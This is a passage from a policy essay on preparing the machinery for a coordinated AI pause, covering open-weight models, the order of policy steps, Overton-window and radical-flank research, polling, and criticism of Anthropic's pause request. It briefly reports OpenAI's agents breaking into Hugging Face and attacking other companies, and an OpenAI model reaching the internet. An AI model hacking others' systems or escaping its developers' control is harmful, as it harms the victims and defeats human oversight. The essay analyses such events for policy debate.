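Preparing early may reduce the risk of misuse. MIRI thinks the risk of permanent authoritarian rule would be relatively low if countries worked together to build the means of stopping, and higher if they waited until one country had a decisive lead. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses. These safeguards are easier to negotiate before anyone can cite an emergency as a reason to skip them. The misuse term in the calculation therefore depends partly on when preparation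 begins and who takes part.

### False confidence

Preparing for a pause could make people less cautious, because they would believe that AI development could be stopped if necessary. Developers might take risks they would otherwise avoid, and legislators might stop worrying, even if nobody had shown that the preparations worked.

A system with many parts can easily be less reliable than it looks. The imagined pause of 2027 had six stages, from noticing the danger to restarting. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance of all six working would be only 53 percent. Monitoring can also advance much faster than the institutions that would act on it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing in detail how governments would see all use of compute but giving no procedure for deciding what to do about it.

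The best remedy is to rehearse. Governments could order a two-day halt at every participating company, have inspectors look for violations, and publish what went wrong. This would reveal broken equipment and missing legal powers, though not whether a rival would obey a two-year halt. It would also give legislators a measured failure rate to replace the general belief that somebody had dealt with the problem.

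### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the model. Fortune reported that Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer, on the day of Zuckerberg's August essay. Huxiu quotes a critic who asked whether American labs wanted to change the rules because the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had just overtaken them.

That motive is possible, but it would not make the machinery useless. A pause on frontier training is meant to stop companies from building the next, more dangerous generation of models. Developers of open models also need many chips to train that generation, so compute limits would apply to them.

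O'Callahan (2026), who signed the letter, adds in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that openness makes Chinese companies easier to check, because everyone would notice if the leading Chinese labs stopped publishing their models. This check works only as long as the labs publish their best models, and a lab could keep a stronger one for internal use.

The objection becomes stronger over time. At recent rates of algorithmic progress, Carlsmith calculates that a developer with 10 percent of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. They might need less time if they started from published models. Carlsmith still expects that a large coalition controlling compute could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. Open models are a good reason to doubt that a pause could last for decades,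 but a much weaker reason not to prepare for a two-year pause.

### Which step comes first

People who accept the case for preparation still disagree about whether to do anything else before it or alongside it.

| Order of action | Proposed by | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at once, and build the machinery afterwards | Irving, Sanders | Continuing is already too dangerous, and the machinery would come too late |
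| Build an "off switch", then halt | Barnett and Scher | There is still time to build it, and alignment may need decades |
| Make an international agreement, then regulate at home | *AI 2040: Plan A* | China would accept a verifiable deal soon enough |
| Regulate at home, then seek an agreement | Lifland and colleagues | The danger may arrive before a deal does, and the US can afford to go first |

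Geoffrey Irving, who defends unilateral pauses, wrote in August that it was not rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab. He would prefer federal laws or treaties to one lab stopping alone, but Mowshowitz quotes his worry that these might take years and "it is not clear we have that time". Irving also expects that if one lab stopped, others would find it easier to stop, though OpenAI's short pauses that year offer little support for this. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but was much less sure than two weeks before.

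Barnett and Scher also think a halt is the best way to avoid extinction. In their plan, governments would first build an "off switch", the machinery needed for a pause, then use it for a short pause and later for a long moratorium. They expect the switch to appeal to officials who doubt that AI could escape human control, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and international instability. MIRI recommends starting with the switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible. The disagreement with Irving is therefore mostly about how much time is left.

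The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation. In its scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, and they use that time to solve alignment and spread AI's power widely. Even with this delay, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

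The main stages in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* are rapid growth in AI in the early 2030s, a mid-decade pause at the level of human geniuses, and then the deployment of millions of systems at that level. The two countries would track 98.5 percent of chips. The plan assumes it would take about ten years before people could train dangerous models on untrackable compute, so alignment research must succeed within roughly that time. Barnett and Scher allow for decades, which would require a much longer halt than Plan A assumes is possible.

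Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Less than a month later, Lifland and colleagues, from the same group, wrote that it might be better to start with domestic regulation. Whether the United States can do that without too much risk depends largely on how a domestic slow-down would affect China.

Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also wants to start with American companies. He proposes an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, with a narrow exemption from antitrust law. The companies would fund an independent body to test models, monitor their internal use and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays. He would wait to deal with China until the companies had solved their own collective action problem.

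Hammond is in a hurry because he expects progress to become explosive once AI fully automates AI research. Improvements that took three to six months in 2026 would then arrive at least every 24 hours, and diplomats would have no time to negotiate once the acceleration began. If progress stays closer to its present rate, there is more time to seek a deal first, and the United States can keep its lead as a bargaining advantage. Mowshowitz thinks most sincere disagreements about AI policy come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do.

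Congress could pass a domestic rule in months, but engineers might need two years to build a verification system that both China and the United States trust. Even a government that plans to regulate its own companies first would therefore have to start work on verification now.

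## How each demand changes the political debate

Governments will build verification or restrict training only if enough politicians think they can support it without losing votes. The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can safely support. Campaigners often choose a demand because they expect it to shift that window, even when nobody is likely to grant the demand soon.

### What Overton meant

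Joseph Overton developed the idea of the Overton window in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to donors how an organisation that takes no part in elections could still influence policy. He arranged the possible policies on an issue from least to most government interference. Politicians could feasibly enact only some of them. For AI, the range might run from no rules, through safety tests and limits on training, to a permanent worldwide ban.

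The Mackinac Center describes politicians mainly as followers. They can occasionally move the Overton window by endorsing a policy outside it, but it usually moves because a society's values and norms slowly change.

Many campaigners also believe they can move the window by asking for more than they expect to get, which makes a smaller demand look moderate. Rebecca Brown writes on an Oxford ethics blog that Overton did want think tanks to bring unthinkable policies into the debate. But the Mackinac Center advises doing this by publishing research, finding persuasive messages and building coalitions. Its example is Candace Lightner, who founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 and lobbied for a higher drinking age and lower alcohol limits. She succeeded after decades of work, which is evidence for patient advocacy but not for exaggerated demands.

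A crisis can shift the Overton window much faster. The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* gives the example of Covid-19, when governments closed businesses and banned travel, which people would not have tolerated a few weeks earlier. If a policy becomes acceptable after both a campaign and a crisis, it is hard to tell which caused the change.

### Extreme tactics and extreme aims

Social scientists have tested part of the campaigners' theory by studying radical flanks, the more extreme wings of movements. A radical flank could make moderates look reasonable by comparison or discredit the whole movement.

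*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested extreme aims separately from extreme tactics. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on farms, and others that it wanted people to stop eating animals altogether. The tactics also varied, so that the group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw blood over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group and rated it.

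The second experiment did the same for the climate movement, with 1,656 people. The table shows their average support for the moderate climate group, on a 100-point scale.

| What the other group wanted | It marched peacefully | It damaged property and threw stones |
|---|---|---|
| To phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| To end all use of fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

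Extreme tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 4 points. Extreme aims raised it by about half a point. That increase could easily be chance, although the experiment could also have missed an effect of up to 3 points. In the animal rights experiment, too, only tactics affected support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues think the moderates seemed less radical next to people who used violence, and that this led readers to identify more with the moderates.

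The extreme group itself lost support. In the animal rights experiment, extreme tactics lowered its rating by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. Extreme aims lowered it by 1.9 points and did not measurably help the moderates.

PauseAI and similar groups mostly combine a far-reaching demand with ordinary tactics such as marches. The experiments give little reason to expect that combination to help or harm people who want milder rules. However, participants rated the groups minutes after reading about them. Over several years, a demand might make a policy familiar, or opponents might convince the public that moderates and radicals are the same.

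A study of a real campaign also found that moderates benefited. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, according to Social Change Lab, which conducted the research. Support tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

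Those people did not become more supportive of climate policies, and if anything the trend was slightly negative. Support rose in the whole sample, but Social Change Lab attributes this mostly to news about the COP27 climate summit, which overlapped with the protests. The study could not separate the effect of Just Stop Oil's tactics from the effect of its aims. For campaigners who want a law, the failure to increase support for the policies matters more than extra sympathy for a moderate charity.

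Disruption also has a cost for the people who use it. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two later experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests alienated people from the activists but not from the wider cause. AI campaigners have mostly kept their distance from the most extreme tactics. When OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by an activist, both PauseAI and a more confrontational group, Stop AI, condemned violence, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

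### Which messages about AI persuade people

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested AI messages on conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

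For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The new script was much more persuasive, and participants stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering. Engagious changed other parts of the script too, so the account may not explain all of the difference. The groups were also small, so the result is only suggestive.

People in the July groups supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So campaigners may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to win their support for incident reports or a kill switch. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly recommends campaigning on nearer harms, such as lost jobs.

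An argument about extinction can still persuade people who choose to listen to it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience was already unusually worried and answered immediately after the discussion, so these results are weak evidence of how the general public would respond.

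### What the polls asked

Most polls ask whether AI is developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". Someone who answers "too fast" might want a worldwide pause, a US law or only a slower rollout of chatbots at work.

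Public opinion on the speed of AI development has been fairly stable. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a 2023 poll in which 72 percent preferred to slow AI down, and one from March 2026 in which 66 percent agreed that it needed to slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent in February. Despite these majorities, many politicians have not supported a slow-down since 2023, probably because few people base their vote on the issue, although 74 percent of voters in a June poll expected it to become more important.

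The AI Policy Institute's June poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), asked more specific questions a week after Anthropic's report. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April survey that made people choose between strict rules and keeping America's lead. In May, Fox News (2026) asked whether the US should coordinate with other countries or act independently.

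| Poll in 2026 | What it asked about | Result | Closest of the three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Whether AI is advancing "too quickly" | 63% said yes | None |
| Change Research, April | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead | A majority in favour | One country slowing down alone |
| Fox News, May | Coordinating with other countries or acting independently | Six in ten Democrats chose the first, six in ten Republicans the second | Whether to act jointly or alone, without mentioning a pause |
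| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban | A pause, with nothing said about other countries |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 66% to 21% for standards | A pause, with nothing said about other countries |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% to 6% in favour | Machinery |
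| AI Policy Institute, June | Coordinating with allies on standards | 55% to 26% in favour | Machinery, but without China |

Even a direct poll question about a pause can leave out who would pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that in an August 2025 survey, 67 percent supported a temporary pause in building AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", to last until regulation was stronger, and 16 percent opposed it. Supporters could have imagined China pausing too, or not thought about China at all.

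A pollster could measure how much public support for a pause depends on coordination by asking half the sample about a pause that China verifiably joins and the other half about a pause by the United States alone. Without that comparison, both sides can cite the same polls. Support also depends on whether AI would be slowed or stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want the first but not the second.

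### A call for everyone to stop

Advocates who make a bold demand for a joint pause hope it will make safety tests and incident reports look modest. The June poll doesn't show whether the idea of a ban makes mandatory standards more attractive. Standards easily beat a ban, but they did even better against no regulation, by 78 percent to 8. To test the effect, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between standards and no regulation, and mention a ban to only some of them.

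Events after the 2023 open letter are at least consistent with the theory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60 percent of the public supported the letter's six-month pause. No such pause followed, but governments held summits on AI safety, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to link their safety institutes. A larger demand might make lesser measures like these acceptable. However, ChatGPT had appeared only four months before the letter, and governments would probably have taken more interest in AI anyway.

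Campaigners for an AI pause have gained political allies since 2023. *Go Mobilize*, an essay about the first AI protests that year, judged that the protesters' lack of political allies outweighed the reasons for optimism. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence. In a poll covered by Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68 percent of voters supported it. Their bill means that elected politicians now think they can defend a pause, although two sponsors are not enough to bring one inside the Overton window.

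The Trump administration and its allies also resisted the calls of 2026, repeating that a slow-down would help China. They already held that position, so their response is weak evidence of a backlash. In a real backlash, people who had accepted milder rules would turn against them because of the demand for a pause. The polls show no sign of this. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 percent in February and March to 68 percent in June and July, and from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans. These increases are small enough to be chance, but a backlash would be expected to produce decreases.

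### A company that stops alone

When a company warns about AI but keeps building it, people have reason to ask why it doesn't stop. If it stopped, it would no longer face that question, and some people argue that the political effect could matter more than the delay to research. They compare stopping to the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, which did not directly slow research but led many researchers and officials to take the danger seriously.

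Economists call such an act a costly signal because an insincere company would be unlikely to do it. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company sincerely fears what it is building.

| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Observer's new estimate that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning | 90% | 80% | 53% |
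| Pauses for two weeks | 50% | 30% | 63% |
| Gives up six months of progress | 50% | 5% | 91% |

A company's warning about AI does little to change the debate, because the warning also brings the company publicity. A short pause is better evidence that the company is worried, but it might have other reasons to pause, such as repairing its systems or hiding a failed training run. A sceptic would therefore be persuaded only by the kind of pause that companies have most reason to avoid.

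OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were weak signals by this standard, because they followed failures that it had to fix anyway. Anthropic's delay in November was a stronger signal because no incident had forced it. But it came 11 days after the company sold shares to the public, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A delay announced before the sale would have been more convincing, because it might have lowered the share price.

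No government is known to have slowed its companies in response to either. If a company stopped alone and lost its customers and best researchers to a rival, opponents of regulation could use its example for years to persuade politicians against slowing down. A solo pause is most likely to help politically if the company says in advance what it hopes others will do, and if it is still strong enough afterwards for people to listen to it.

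### Asking only for the machinery

A request to prepare for a pause can attract people who disagree about pausing, as the employees' July letter did. In the June poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported the off switch. It was easy to support because respondents were not told how the switch would work, who would control it or what it would cost. Overall support for coordination with allies, which would require negotiations, was 31 points lower.

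Building the machinery for a joint pause can also win over people who oppose a US slow-down. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. They objected only to unilateral restraint, so a campaigner who assumed they opposed any restraint would have missed possible allies.

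The smaller request risks becoming the most that anyone asks for. The June poll provides some evidence of this. The temporary ban had 63 percent support when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21 percent when voters could choose standards instead. Support for banning a local data centre likewise fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative included safeguards. A government that offered some monitoring and an off switch might satisfy most of the people who would otherwise demand a halt.

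Whether that is a loss depends on what the public wanted. The AI Policy Institute interprets the votes for a ban mostly as a refusal to leave AI unregulated. If that is right, standards give those voters what they were asking for. Someone who believes that only a halt can prevent extinction will see the same result as a warning. That person would be safest asking for a trigger and a deadline along with the machinery for a pause, so that politicians cannot build the machinery and then do nothing more.

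### How an option became a freeze

Anthropic's June report asked for the option to pause, but many readers would have learned about it from headlines that left out the option. The text of *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, quotes the company's wish for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" and its warning that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped. Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) has a headline saying that the company "urges a global pause", but its text explains that several labs in several countries would have to agree to it.

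Anthropic was partly responsible, because its report made three separate judgements about pausing, and a journalist with room for only one in a headline would naturally choose the most dramatic.

The misreading made Anthropic look hypocritical. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, five days after the report, and finds this at odds with a "public call to halt frontier R&D". Yet the same analysis explains elsewhere that Anthropic wanted a conditional, collective pause, and the release was consistent with that. A joint pause would need Chinese labs, and this account encourages Chinese readers to see the proposal as part of Anthropic's preparations to sell shares.

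Calling Anthropic's request a freeze also helped opponents dismiss the preparations for a possible pause. Critics replied that a global pause could not be enforced. That is a serious objection to stopping now, but it is also a reason to fund research on verification, which was much of what Anthropic had asked for.

The polls don't suggest that the headlines helped campaigners for a pause. In May, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in late July, 63 percent said it was advancing too quickly. The headlines could still conceivably have helped, since a reader who thinks a leading AI company wants a freeze may find the idea more respectable, and the Mackinac Center acknowledges that mistakes and false beliefs can also move the Overton window.

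### Should companies be setting the pace?

Many critics focused more on Anthropic itself than on what it had asked for. The company had filed confidential papers for its share sale three days before the report, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. Nolan recalls that Trump's adviser David Sacks had earlier accused it of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it wanted the government to write rules that hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects the charge. Altman had called its approach "fear-based marketing", according to Fudan University, and the analyst Holger Mueller asked whether it wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead.

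Self-interest explains some of Anthropic's demands better than others. A joint pause would preserve the current ranking of companies, with Anthropic at or near the top. Costly inspections could also deter new companies, though Anthropic would face them as well. Self-interest is the weakest explanation for a solo slow-down, such as Anthropic's delay in November.

Karpf makes the strongest version of the criticism. He accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine and agrees that commercial incentives push companies towards carelessness. But he thinks Amodei puts his business ahead of these fears, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company would revise them as soon as they became inconvenient.

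Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, as regulators do in banks. Bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose large fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have neither advantage. Karpf also asks who would pay them. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's investors paid them well, they would not be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

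This is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluators. It describes Amodei's whole position less fairly, since he has asked governments to make evaluators compulsory and to limit the pace by law. Karpf would answer that a company should not design the law that regulates it. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

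The public largely shares his distrust. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Voters in the June poll preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24. A proposal may therefore lose support when an AI executive is its best-known advocate, as the conservative focus groups suggest. That doesn't make a joint pause a bad idea, because a self-interested company can still be right about the danger.

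### Incidents or advocacy?

The order of events from 2023 to 2026 gives some indication of what moved politicians and companies.

| Date | Demand or event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The open letter asks all labs to stop for six months | Summits and a network of safety institutes, but no pause |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities | In early June, an executive order gives the government 30 days to review the most powerful models before release |
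| June 4, 2026 | Anthropic asks for the option to pause | Criticism from rivals and people close to the White House |
| July 21, 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident | The employees' letter a week later, and OpenAI's slow-down in August |
| September 2026 | Amodei publishes his plan for pacing, and an OpenAI model reaches the internet | Altman and Musk respond favourably to Amodei, and six companies sign the White House Accord |

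The executive order came two days before Anthropic's report, so the report cannot have caused it. In early June, OpenAI was saying that elected governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. By the end of July, after OpenAI's own agents had attacked other companies, Altman was calling pacing a common interest. His change of tone is easier to explain by that incident than by Anthropic's arguments.

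Advocacy still influenced what people did after the incidents. The White House Accord's external auditors resemble the evaluators Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier. The employees' letter appeared only a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, so its organisers had probably already started work on it. More capable models may also have caused both the incidents and the warnings, in which case neither would fully explain the change.

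The incidents seem to have affected companies and officials more than the public as a whole. The YouGov poll of late July began four days after OpenAI's disclosure and found no surge of concern about the speed of AI development. One reason may be that few people had heard the news. Most of the Engagious participants had not heard about the Hugging Face incident before their focus group, and many were horrified when they learned of it.
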